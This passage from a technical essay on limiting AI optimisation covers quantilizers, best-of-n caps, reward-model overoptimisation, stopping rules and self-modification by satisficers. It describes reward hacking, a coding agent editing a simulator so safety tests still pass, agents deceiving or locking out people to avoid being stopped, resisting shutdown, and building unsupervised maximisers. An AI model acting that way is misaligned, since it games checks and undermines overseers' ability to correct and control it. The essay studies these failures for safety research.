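The best setting here is q = 0.2, but only because k is 0.02. If k were 0.1, the same setting would guarantee 0.4, no more than imitation does. Demski and Garrabrant worry about such a setting, which they describe as a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it, while the risk grows until the agent fails, possibly all at once. A developer who watches only the proxy score would see it rise from 0.90 in the second row to 0.99 in the last.

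Carey shows that other mixtures of imitation and optimisation can lack this protection. An agent that maximises the proxy plus a bonus for acting like a person may still take the same action every time. If that action carries the hidden harm, the loss has no limit.

The theorem limits expected harm but doesn't preserve hidden benefits. Suppose half of ordinary actions do 1,000 units of unmeasured good and the other half do 1,000 units of unmeasured harm. Imitating them breaks even on average. A quantilizer whose proxy ranks the harmful half higher does 1,000 units of harm every time, which the theorem allows because expected harm has only doubled from 500. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. In a forum post, *When to use quantilization*, he argues that this is the realistic case for a fully general, autonomous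 agent, since its actions have far-reaching good and bad effects. He leaves the question open for narrower tasks.

### Capping the number of samples

A plain sampling budget gives nearly the same protection. In best-of-n sampling the agent draws n plans independently from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest proxy score. Let p be the probability that a single draw is harmful. The agent can choose a harmful plan only if it has drawn at least one, so

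$$P(\text{harmful choice}) \le 1 - (1-p)^n \le np$$

If one plan in a million is harmful and the agent draws 1,000, the probability of a harmful choice is at most one in a thousand. This holds even if the proxy ranks every harmful plan above every harmless one. If the agent draws n plans, the expected harm of its choice is at most n times the expected harm of a single draw, because the chosen plan can't do more harm than all n plans combined.

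Best-of-n therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, though the quantilizer's plans rank slightly higher on average. On average, the best of 100 sampled plans is about 1% from the top of the distribution, while a plan picked at random from the top 1% is 0.5% from the top.

The budget is useful only if good plans are much more common than harmful ones. If one draw in 100 gives a good plan on average, 300 draws will include at least one about 95% of the time, while the chance of drawing a one-in-a-million harm stays below 0.03%. But if the good plan is also one in a million, any budget large enough to find it will probably turn up the harmful one too. The bound also covers only the chance of harm, not how the average quality of the chosen plan changes as n grows.

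The safety depends on how selective the agent is, rather than how much it computes. A small sample helps because it leaves the agent little to select from. But an agent could also draw a million plans and pick at random from the best 10,000. It would use 10,000 times as much computation as best-of-100, and the probability of a harmful choice would still be at most 100p, where p is the probability that a single draw is harmful. Designers can therefore let the agent compute a lot and keep the protection, provided that the last step is a random draw from a large enough pool.

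### Where the bound fails

The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If one ordinary plan in 100 is harmful, best-of-100 has no guarantee, because np is already 1. A language model's own outputs are a convenient base distribution, but training may have taught the model to cheat on tests, which would make cheating an ordinary plan. To be 95% confident that harmful plans turn up less than once in a million draws, testers would need about three million draws without a harmful one, and they would have to be able to recognise harm. A base distribution learned from human behaviour is probably less accurate about things people almost never do than about things they do often, and the guarantee concerns the rare ones.

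The proof for best-of-n also assumes that the draws are independent, but most planners produce new plans by adjusting ones they have already scored. Suppose a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and one particular combination is harmful. A random plan has about a one-in-a-million chance of being the harmful one. If the proxy score rises a little with each choice that matches the harmful combination, a planner can start from any plan, flip one choice at a time, and keep each change that raises the score. It reaches the harmful plan after scoring at most 21 plans. An agent that drew 21 plans independently would have about a 2-in-100,000 chance of drawing the harmful one.

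A language model that drafts a plan, finds a weakness in it and revises it is a planner of this kind, so a budget of 1,000 tokens doesn't carry the same guarantee as a limit of 1,000 samples. A designer could restore the bound by treating each finished plan, with all the reasoning behind it, as a single draw. But p would then have to cover every harmful plan that the reasoning discovers, and nobody can assume that it stays at one in a million as the reasoning gets longer.

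Most agents also act more than once. If an agent uses best-of-n separately at each of T steps, each choice can become up to n times as likely as under the base distribution, and a sequence of T choices up to n^T times as likely. Suppose a coding agent makes six small changes to a program, choosing each from ten equally common options. No single change is harmful, but one combination, with a base probability of one in a million, opens a security hole. If the proxy scores the six options in that combination highest, best-of-10 picks the relevant option 65% of the time at each step and completes the combination in about 8% of runs. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would complete it every time. Taylor was aware of this problem, and MIRI mentions her finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

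The compounding affects only harms that several steps build up together. If the steps are independent and each does separate damage, total expected harm is still at most n times that of the base distribution. The designer can also avoid compounding by having the agent draw n complete six-step plans and choose among them, which brings the factor back to n. But this can make the agent much less useful. If good work needs a one-in-ten choice at each of the six steps, only one complete plan in a million is good, and an agent that draws ten plans will almost never find a good one.

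### Corrupted rewards and early experiments

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies quantilisation to an agent that can't trust its reward signal. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum. An ordinary learner would stay in the shower. The paper's quantilising agent visits every state, notes the reward it observes in each, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

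They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that high ones are plentiful, so that for any δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states reach it. If a fraction ε of all states is corrupt, then in the worst case every corrupt state looks good and is truly worth nothing. The agent picks a corrupt state with probability at most ε/(1 − δ), so its average true reward is at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\delta}\right)$$

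The guaranteed reward is largest when δ = 1 − √ε. With one state in 1,000 corrupt (ε = 0.001), δ is about 0.97 and the agent gets at least 0.94 of the best possible reward. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary learner can end up with almost no reward.

The agent has to randomise over outcomes, because randomising over actions can do much worse. Everitt and colleagues imagine one action that leads to a good state and many that lead to the same corrupt one. An agent that picks its actions partly at random will mostly end up in the corrupt state, while one that picks at random between the two states will reach the good one half the time.

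They tested the idea on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. The table below gives the average true rewards over 100 runs after a million steps. The last column is a simple calculation of what an even pick among the corrupt tile and the goal tiles would earn.

| Goal tiles | Ordinary learner | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even pick |
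|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the agent did about as well as picking evenly at random, and far better than the ordinary learner. With one goal tile it did worse, and at the stricter settings it mostly settled on the corrupt tile. Individual runs varied widely, as you would expect from an agent that makes one random choice and sticks to it.

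The agent in this design searches at least as much as an ordinary learner, visiting every state, including the shower, before it chooses. This is harmless on a grid but would be dangerous where a single visit could do lasting damage. Everitt and colleagues describe a more general version for agents that can't stay in one place, but say it is for theoretical purposes only, because it needs far too much data, memory and computation.

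Carey's experiments used human demonstrations as the base distribution. In one task, the proxy rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and a trained optimiser leaned forward until it fell over. In another, the optimiser trapped a pinball between two bumpers and scored indefinitely. Quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimiser in both tasks and in a third, which involved a car between two hills. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on pinball and the car task, although Carey sums up the results as a win over the baselines. Pinball was the only task where the theorem applied, so this is a weak result for the theory. However, the quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

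### Aiming at a target

Since 2023, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have worked on agents that don't maximise anything, in a project called SatisfIA. Their agent gets an aspiration, a target value or range for some quantity, and tries to make the expected total match it. Unlike a satisficer, which accepts any amount above its threshold, this agent also tries not to exceed its target.

For each situation and action, the basic algorithm calculates the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could still reach. It picks one action that would fall short of the target and one that would overshoot, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target. After each step, it adjusts the target for the remaining steps. Suppose the agent has a target of four apples, and the market sells them in packs of three. If it can buy one pack or two, it buys one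 with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3. Heitzig and colleagues prove that the agent can hit its target in expectation if its model of the world is right and the target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach at the start.

Hitting an average isn't enough for safety, as proponents of this approach admit. An agent with a target for global temperature could meet it on average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Similarly, an agent with a target of a 0.95 chance of a pink car could take over the paint factory with probability 0.95 and otherwise do nothing.

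The design's main attraction is the room it leaves for other criteria. Usually only one or a few policies maximise an objective, but many meet a target, so the designers can prefer policies that change the environment less, involve less unusual behaviour, or give the agent less power. The agent would have to apply these criteria mildly, as with a penalty on side effects.

The design is a strange case of limited deliberation, because the agent has to work out how it would maximise the quantity to find the range of totals it can reach, but then does not maximise it. Heitzig and colleagues also assume that programmers write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the learned model of the world. This rules out agents that consist of one large neural network, as most of today's language-model agents do.

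### What the limit costs

The main practical objection to satisficers and quantilizers, made in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is that they restrict an agent uniformly and so lose too much performance for the safety they add. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes a random plan from the top 1% whether it is booking a meeting room or designing a drug, and whether or not there is an exploit available. Google DeepMind's researchers are more hopeful about MONA, which uses a short training horizon. MONA also reduces performance, but according to Google DeepMind (2025) it was the first work to demonstrate safety benefits from short-term optimisation in language models.

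How much performance a cap removes depends on how the quality of plans is distributed. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 plans is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.9 above it. Going from 1,000 draws to a million therefore improves the best plan by about 1.6 standard deviations but multiplies the bound on harm by 1,000. For many everyday tasks that improvement would not justify the looser bound, and a cap would remove little of value. The objection is much stronger where nearly all the value lies in very rare plans, such as a proof that a model would write once in a billion attempts, because any cap low enough to offer real protection would prevent the agent from finding them.

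But designers don't have to apply the same cap everywhere. A proof checker is a proxy with hardly any errors to exploit, so an agent could search for proofs without a cap and have a tight one for tasks such as managing a company's money. Taylor had a related idea, which MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilisation. The designers specify a restricted domain in which the quantilizer must have a low impact, and allow it to have a large impact elsewhere. Both ideas address the complaint about uniformity, but they require somebody to know in advance where the proxy is unreliable.

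A cap also becomes less restrictive as the base distribution improves, because the top 1% of a strong model's plans may be better than the best plan a weaker model could find. I expect this to help ordinary work more than safety, since a stronger model may also be better at producing harmful plans, which would raise p.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes explicit limits on an agent's tool calls, spending and exposure to risk as part of practical safe planning. It finds that such methods also typically give up some autonomy and optimality in return for predictability. Developers who accept that trade-off when limiting tool calls might also accept it when limiting selectivity, if experiments showed that the loss was small.

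### Modest goals that still conflict with people

Some critics think these designs address the wrong problem. An agent whose goal is to make only a few trillion paperclips, rather than as many as possible, may still predict that people will object and switch it off. Stopping them from interfering would then be part of a sensible plan, even if the agent's goal doesn't require an exact number of paperclips.

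*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes quantilizers in a general treatment of "retargetable" decision rules, meaning rules that designers can point at many different goals. Its argument is based on counting outcomes. Suppose 99 of 100 possible outcomes require the agent to stay switched on. If the base distribution gives all 100 the same probability, a quantilizer will stay switched on 99% of the time, averaged over all the goals it might have. This holds for any value of q, so making the agent less choosy by raising q does not help.

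The counting argument's weak point is its assumption of an even base distribution. Taylor's proposal relies on a distribution in which seizing control is very unusual. If a person in the agent's position would resist being switched off one time in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 making a single decision will resist at most one time in 100, whatever the quantilizer's goal. So the counting argument is a good reason not to pick plans evenly from everything possible, but a much weaker reason not to pick from what people ordinarily do.

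The paperclip example is harder to answer when the agent can't meet its threshold without dealing with human opposition. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people will stop the project if the agent doesn't intervene. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 then has to intervene. It could win them over, deceive them or lock them out, because any plan that meets the threshold is acceptable. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would also make it acceptable to leave them alone, but the designers would have to know about the opposition to choose that number.

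Heitzig and colleagues agree that conflicting goals are a severe problem and treat it as separate from maximisation. They want the system to refuse tasks that would probably interfere with what other people want, and suggest that for the most powerful systems a human jury might have to approve each plan. Both proposals require the system or the jury to recognise the conflict before the agent acts. Limiting selectivity was supposed to make that unnecessary.

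## When more search against a flawed objective makes outcomes worse

The sampling bound for best-of-n limits the chance of a harmful choice, but it doesn't show whether considering a thousandth candidate makes the agent's choice better or worse on average. That depends on the kind of error in the proxy. With some flawed proxies, the agent's choices keep improving however long it searches.

In the simplest regressional case, the proxy is the true value plus an independent error. When both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, best-of-n sampling gives these results:

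| Candidates | Average proxy score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Half of the winning score is always error, but the true value keeps rising as the number of candidates grows. Capping the search at 10 candidates would give the designers a true value of 1.09 instead of 2.29, without protecting them from anything.

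### Heavy-tailed errors

Search keeps helping in this example because the normal distribution has a light tail, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

A candidate that scores 10 might have a true value of 2 and an error of 8, or a true value of 0 and an error of 10. A true value of 0 is seven times as common as a true value of 2. If errors are normally distributed, the first explanation is still about 9 million times likelier, because an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 8. But if the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, an error of 10 is about 40% as common as an error of 8. The second explanation is then three times likelier than the first, so the high score is mostly evidence of a large error.

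Under this second kind of error, the winner among 1,000 candidates has an average true value of roughly 0.4, and the winner among a million has about 0.04. The average rises from zero, peaks below 1,000 candidates and then falls back toward zero, so limiting the search to near the peak would preserve most of its benefit.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then the average true value of candidates scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. Despite the paper's title, the agent does no worse on average than if it had picked at random, because with independent errors a higher true value always makes a candidate more likely to pass the threshold.

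Maier and colleagues describe a wider range of outcomes. When the true value has the heavier tail, optimisation stays useful. As the error's tail grows heavier by comparison, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case the expected true value falls without limit. This unlimited fall requires errors that depend on the true value, for example because the highest-scoring plans use up things the designers care about.

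The limit that developers most often use when training language models on human feedback also fails when rewards are heavy-tailed. They subtract from the reward a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the base model's. Suppose again that a score above x has a base probability of 1/x³. Scores above 1,000 then average 1,500, so a model that raises their probability from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to its average reward, with a divergence of only 0.15. It can gain the same 15 with a divergence of about 0.0003 by producing scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs. By comparison, best-of-10 sampling, which few people would consider extreme, has a divergence of 1.4. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed rewards there is always a policy with as much proxy reward and as little divergence as you like.

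Best-of-n is safer here because it raises the probability of any single output by at most a factor of n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the failure for a broad class of heavy tails, because the reward grows only as a power of log n. The 1/x³ tail is too heavy to belong to that class.

### Light tails are not enough

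Kwa and colleagues also tested real reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 passages written by a chat model. Most sets of scores were roughly normally distributed, and one was ambiguous. They then searched for strings that one of the reward models would wrongly score highly. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, while causing a divergence of more than 13. These reward models therefore probably have light-tailed errors.

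That would settle the matter if the errors were also independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the errors depend on quality. True values are again standard normal. The proxy adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for candidates with a true value between −1 and 1, and is exactly right for all others. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails.

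Candidates that score 2 have an average true value of about 0.87, while those that score 4 average only 0.29. At a score of 4, ordinary candidates that got there by luck outnumber those that deserve the score by about 150 to 1. At still higher scores the average slowly rises back towards 1, not towards the limit of 0 that Kwa and colleagues give, because the highest scores come increasingly from the top of the ordinary range. An agent that searched hard would gain far less than if the errors were independent, and over part of the range being more selective would make its choices worse.

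Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the best-known early result on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised a language model against reward models trained on a "gold standard" reward function. The gold score rose at first and then fell. The fall was gentler when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

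### A geometric explanation and a stopping rule

The same rise and fall can happen without any random error in the scores. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied it in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. The possible points fill a flat-sided solid. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward is how far its point lies in that direction.

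In a two-dimensional version, the agent starts in the middle of a room where the true objective points east and the proxy points 60 degrees north of east. It walks in the proxy's direction, and each metre takes it half a metre further east, so the proxy and the true objective rise together. Then it reaches a wall that runs from south-east to north-west. It can still increase the proxy by sliding north-west along the wall. Each metre of sliding takes it 0.26 metres further in the proxy's direction but also 0.71 metres west, so the true objective now falls as the proxy rises.

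If the proxy pointed only 30 degrees north of east, the agent would slide south-east instead, and both the proxy and the true objective would keep rising. A fall in the true objective is therefore less likely when the angle between the two is small. It becomes more likely as optimisation continues, because each new wall turns the agent further from its original direction.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. With the proxy scaled to length 1, the agent should stop as soon as its proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ, where θ is the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true objective. In the first room, θ is 60 degrees and sin θ is 0.87. Walking freely gains 1 per metre and sliding along the wall gains 0.26, so the agent correctly stops when it reaches the wall.

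In the second room, θ is 30 degrees and sin θ is 0.5. The agent again stops at the wall, although sliding on would have taken it further east. It has to stop because it knows only that the true objective lies within 30 degrees of the proxy. If the true objective pointed 60 degrees north of east, sliding south-east would make the outcome worse.

They tested the rule in 30,400 simulated cases, using small grids, cliffs, branching trees and random worlds. Each proxy mixed the true reward with a randomly chosen one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. This figure depends on how they generated the worlds and proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in real systems. The drops were less severe in agents with a short planning horizon, which fits the case for MONA.

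The rule prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The losses were smaller when θ was small. This is a large loss, because in four cases out of five there was no drop to prevent.

The protection also depends on a true upper bound for θ. If the proxy is further from the true objective than the designers believe, the agent can do as badly as it would with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. Either method might give a reasonable estimate, but if that estimate is below the true θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

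### Finding the peak for best-of-n

For best-of-n sampling, a designer who knows the true values can calculate the peak exactly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an example small enough to work out by hand. A model gives a good answer 49% of the time (true value 0.9), a mediocre one 49% of the time (0.6) and a "hack" 2% of the time (0.4). The proxy ranks the good answer above the mediocre one but puts the hack above both. With these numbers, the average true value of the chosen answer is:

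| Samples | Average true value | Chance of choosing the hack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.47 | 87% |

The best number of samples is four. The proxy ranks 98% of ordinary answers correctly, so anyone who checked it on a few dozen of them would probably think it was good.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call this peak the hacking threshold. Beyond it, the proxy score keeps rising while the true value falls. They compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. According to their main theorem, the true value can change in only four ways as the number of samples grows: it rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout.

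The theorem as printed is too general, because it covers every bounded true reward. Suppose that, in order of proxy score, the bottom half of a model's answers are wrong, the next 40% are right, the next 9.9% are wrong but impressive, and the top 0.1% are right. The chance that the highest-scoring sample is right is 40% with one sample, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 99% with 5,000. This curve turns twice. To get only four shapes, one must also assume that true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Without that assumption, a designer who has seen performance recover can't be sure that it won't fall again. In this example, it would fall again with enough samples if the top millionth of the answers were also wrong.

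Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the threshold using both proxy scores and true scores for a sample of answers. This is reasonable for mathematics problems with known solutions, but the designers of an agent managing a company don't have the true scores.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show what the best number of samples depends on. They bound the loss compared with a good policy that the designers would like to match. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

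$$\text{loss} \lesssim \frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

where N is the number of samples. C is large when the base model rarely produces the good policy's answers, and ε is the proxy's typical (root-mean-square) error on ordinary answers. More samples make it likelier that the agent has found a good answer, which shrinks the first term. They also take the agent into the tail of the distribution, where the proxy is less reliable, and the second term grows.

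With C at 10 and ε at 0.01, the bound reaches its minimum of 0.19 at about 160 samples and rises to 0.33 by 1,000. Reducing the proxy's error, ε, to 0.001 moves the minimum to about 740 samples and lowers it to 0.04. So a more accurate proxy lets the agent search more and gain more from searching. Huang and colleagues warn that in practice it may be impossible to know when more search starts to make outcomes worse, especially as that point varies from prompt to prompt.

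In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) try to set the level of caution for each prompt according to how the highest proxy scores are spread. Their method searches more aggressively if high scores are rare and more cautiously if many answers cluster near the maximum. (They call such a cluster a heavy tail, almost the opposite of how Kwa and colleagues use the term.) On mathematics and multiple-choice benchmarks with up to 1,024 samples, the method reached higher true scores than a uniformly cautious one and avoided the decline that occurred with best-of-n. But it uses only the proxy's scores, and their spread can be the same whether the proxy gives top marks to a good answer or a bad one.

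### Average value or win rate

Another weakness of best-of-N is that a larger N both finds better answers and makes the agent pickier. Huang and colleagues separate these effects with a method they call inference-time pessimism. It can draw any number of answers, and it accepts each answer scoring above a cutoff with a probability proportional to how far the score exceeds the cutoff. This limits how much more likely any answer becomes than it was under the base model.

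They prove that this method has a performance floor that holds however many samples it draws, and that its loss can be as low as about ε√C, or 0.03 in the example above. Best-of-N can't match that loss in general, even with the ideal N. Designers still have to choose the penalty's strength, and the ideal strength depends on C and ε, which they may not know.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n because they judge a method by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answer beats an ordinary one. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They argue that win rate suits language models better, because reward models usually learn from pairwise comparisons and nobody observes a true numerical reward.

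This is a fair point about chatbots, but win rate is a poor measure of safety. An agent that does better work than usual 99 times in 100, but deletes the company's records the other time, has a win rate of 99%. The cases where best-of-n does badly on average value contain a few rare answers with very high or very low value, which barely affect win rate. A limit on search is supposed to address those cases.

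Even on win rate, best-of-N gets worse once N is too large. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers and picking one at random from the top N/M, which is in effect Taylor's quantilizer with q = 1/M. The part of their bound due to the proxy's mistakes then grows with M rather than N, so drawing more answers does no damage. They still expect most developers to prefer plain best-of-N when they can tune N, which is probably right for ordinary products.

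### Marking down doubtful scores

All these methods restrict how the agent uses the proxy's scores without changing them. Designers could instead lower the scores they have reason to doubt and let the agent search freely. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do this in *From Curiosity to Caution* by training a second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. This network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it has seen, so the method treats the prediction error as a measure of doubt and subtracts a multiple of it from the answer's score.

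The test used Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with up to 512 samples per question. The table gives the percentage of right answers at the best number of samples, then at 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
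| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The GSM8K row is the best evidence so far that correcting a proxy can beat limiting the search. A designer who knew the best stopping point for the ordinary reward model would have got 79.3%. With the corrected score, the model got 81.1% at 512 samples without anyone choosing a stopping point. In one case, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, methodical and wrong, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

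On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty worked best without the reward model. The second network had trained only on GSM8K questions, so these benchmarks were outside its training data too, but choosing answers that looked normal to it still worked better than including the reward model's scores. Those scores seem to have added more error than useful information on these benchmarks.

But the penalty is also a proxy. It measures how familiar an answer is, so a brilliant answer in an unusual form would lose points while a common mistake in a familiar form would not. Yu and colleagues found that second networks which predicted the activations more accurately were often less useful, because they also predicted them well for strange answers. With enough search, an agent might find answers that exploit errors in both networks, and a test with 512 samples is weak evidence about a search through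 millions. Even within that range, accuracy on GSM8K fell 1.5 points from its peak.

### What a designer has to know

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that correcting the proxy isn't enough for a very capable agent. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and edits the simulator so the tests still pass. The designers could patch either fault once they noticed it, but there are too many possible faults to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an objective safe enough for unlimited optimisation would have to contain an enormous amount of information about what people want.

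The amount of information needed depends on the inputs to Marklund and colleagues' formula. The minimum number of bits is a factor for how rarely an arbitrary goal turns out well, divided by the chance that a capable agent can bring about any one particular outcome. If that chance is one in a million, the rarity figure is 1% and the safety threshold is 0.5 on their scale, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 300 kilobytes, which is not prohibitive. They get far larger numbers by supposing that specifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes. Their basic theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones, and they relax this only by grouping outcomes into clusters. The argument gives good reason to doubt that designers can find every fault, but its numbers shouldn't be relied on much.

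They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers can supply, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation that leaves them better off than they would be with an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings or their wishes. This supports the idea of a limit, but the theorem only establishes that such a level exists. It doesn't give designers a way to find it, and the improvement could be tiny.

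To set a limit well, designers need to know how large the proxy's worst errors are and whether those errors are concentrated in plans of a certain quality. Capping the reward removes the heaviest tail without any measurement, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with capped profits would ignore the largest gains and losses.

Reviewing the plans an agent selects is more informative than reviewing unselected ones. Suppose one plan in 10,000 has a flaw, and the proxy ranks any plan with that flaw first. People who reviewed 100 unselected plans would almost certainly miss the flaw. If they reviewed 100 selected plans, each ranked best of 1,000 by the proxy, they would see it about ten times. The agent would have to generate 100,000 plans, but people would judge only 100. This works only if the reviewers can recognise the flaw and the agent doesn't carry out the plans during the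 test. The results also apply only to the amount of search tested, and it would take experiments to find out whether longer reasoning by a language model has the same effect as drawing more samples.

Where reviewers can test the proxy for errors, correcting it is usually better than limiting search, because correction improves the best outcome the agent can reach and lets it search further before outcomes get worse. A limit is still useful against errors the reviewers missed. A sensible limit would be no higher than the largest search whose results people have checked.

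## Whether a limited agent would keep its limits if it could rewrite itself

A limit that people have checked protects them only while it stays in force. An agent that writes software may be able to edit its own program, start a copy of itself with different settings, or write another agent to do its work. A design is reflectively stable if an agent with that design would keep it despite having these options. Arbital distinguishes this from the weaker property of reflective consistency, which means that an agent approves of its present way of deciding but may also approve of other ways.

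### From satisficer to maximiser

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) compares a satisficer with an agent that maximises the same utility. The maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes takes another, so expected utility is at least as high with the maximiser. Armstrong allows an exception where other agents punish maximisers. If the satisficer has any plan that meets its threshold, it can also meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the plan to its new self. When the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is easier.

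The agent that needs a 0.95 chance of a pink car might take hundreds of planning steps to find paint, a sprayer and a willing car owner, but it might need to change only one line of code to replace "accept a plan above 0.95" with "take the best plan".

The argument shows only that a satisficer would find the rewrite acceptable, which is a weaker claim than the post's title. A reader of the post objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change anything. That seems right, and whether such an agent rewrites itself depends on which acceptable option it considers first.

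But another reader, BruceyB, found a case where the satisficer has a positive reason to change. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she declines, he offers her 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she rewrote herself as a maximiser, she would hold out for the 10 and expect 9, which meets the threshold.

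Sally could also get an expected 9 without rewriting herself, by making a binding promise to decline the first prize. A satisficer that chose its whole strategy before the show would not need to rewrite itself either. The pressure to self-modify comes from applying the threshold to one choice at a time, and it disappears if the threshold is low enough. With a threshold of 8.5, Sally can stay a satisficer. Arbital had granted that satisficers are at least reflectively consistent, but the example is still enough for Armstrong to deny this in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017).

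Several readers blamed the definition. A threshold on the expected number of paperclips lets the agent accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. These readers preferred to cap the utility function by counting paperclips only up to 9. An agent with that function would reject the gamble, but it already maximises a capped quantity and has the same reason as the pink-car agent to keep raising its probability of success.

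### Building a maximiser instead

Even if the agent could not edit itself, it could build a separate maximiser. Arbital compares this to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work, since that takes only a bounded amount of effort. A limit on the first agent's effort would not limit the maximiser's. A reader of Armstrong's post added that the maximiser may keep running unsupervised after the satisficer has what it needs. The satisficer's goal gives it no reason to switch the maximiser off.

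Arbital proposes counting a helper's optimisation against the limit of the agent that built it. Building a helper that optimises just as mildly as the agent could be acceptable, but building one that optimises harder would not be, however little work it took. It is hard to decide what counts as a helper, because even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a target, and many devices fall between a thermostat and a full agent. Banning them all would leave the agent unable to do much, while banning only full agents would still allow a lot of strong optimisation by other means.

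### Adding an upper bound

A satisficer would accept rewriting itself as a maximiser, because more expected utility never takes it below its threshold. Armstrong's 2017 post describes a doubly bounded satisficer, which tries to keep expected utility between a floor and a ceiling. This agent has no general reason to become a maximiser, because a maximiser might exceed the ceiling.

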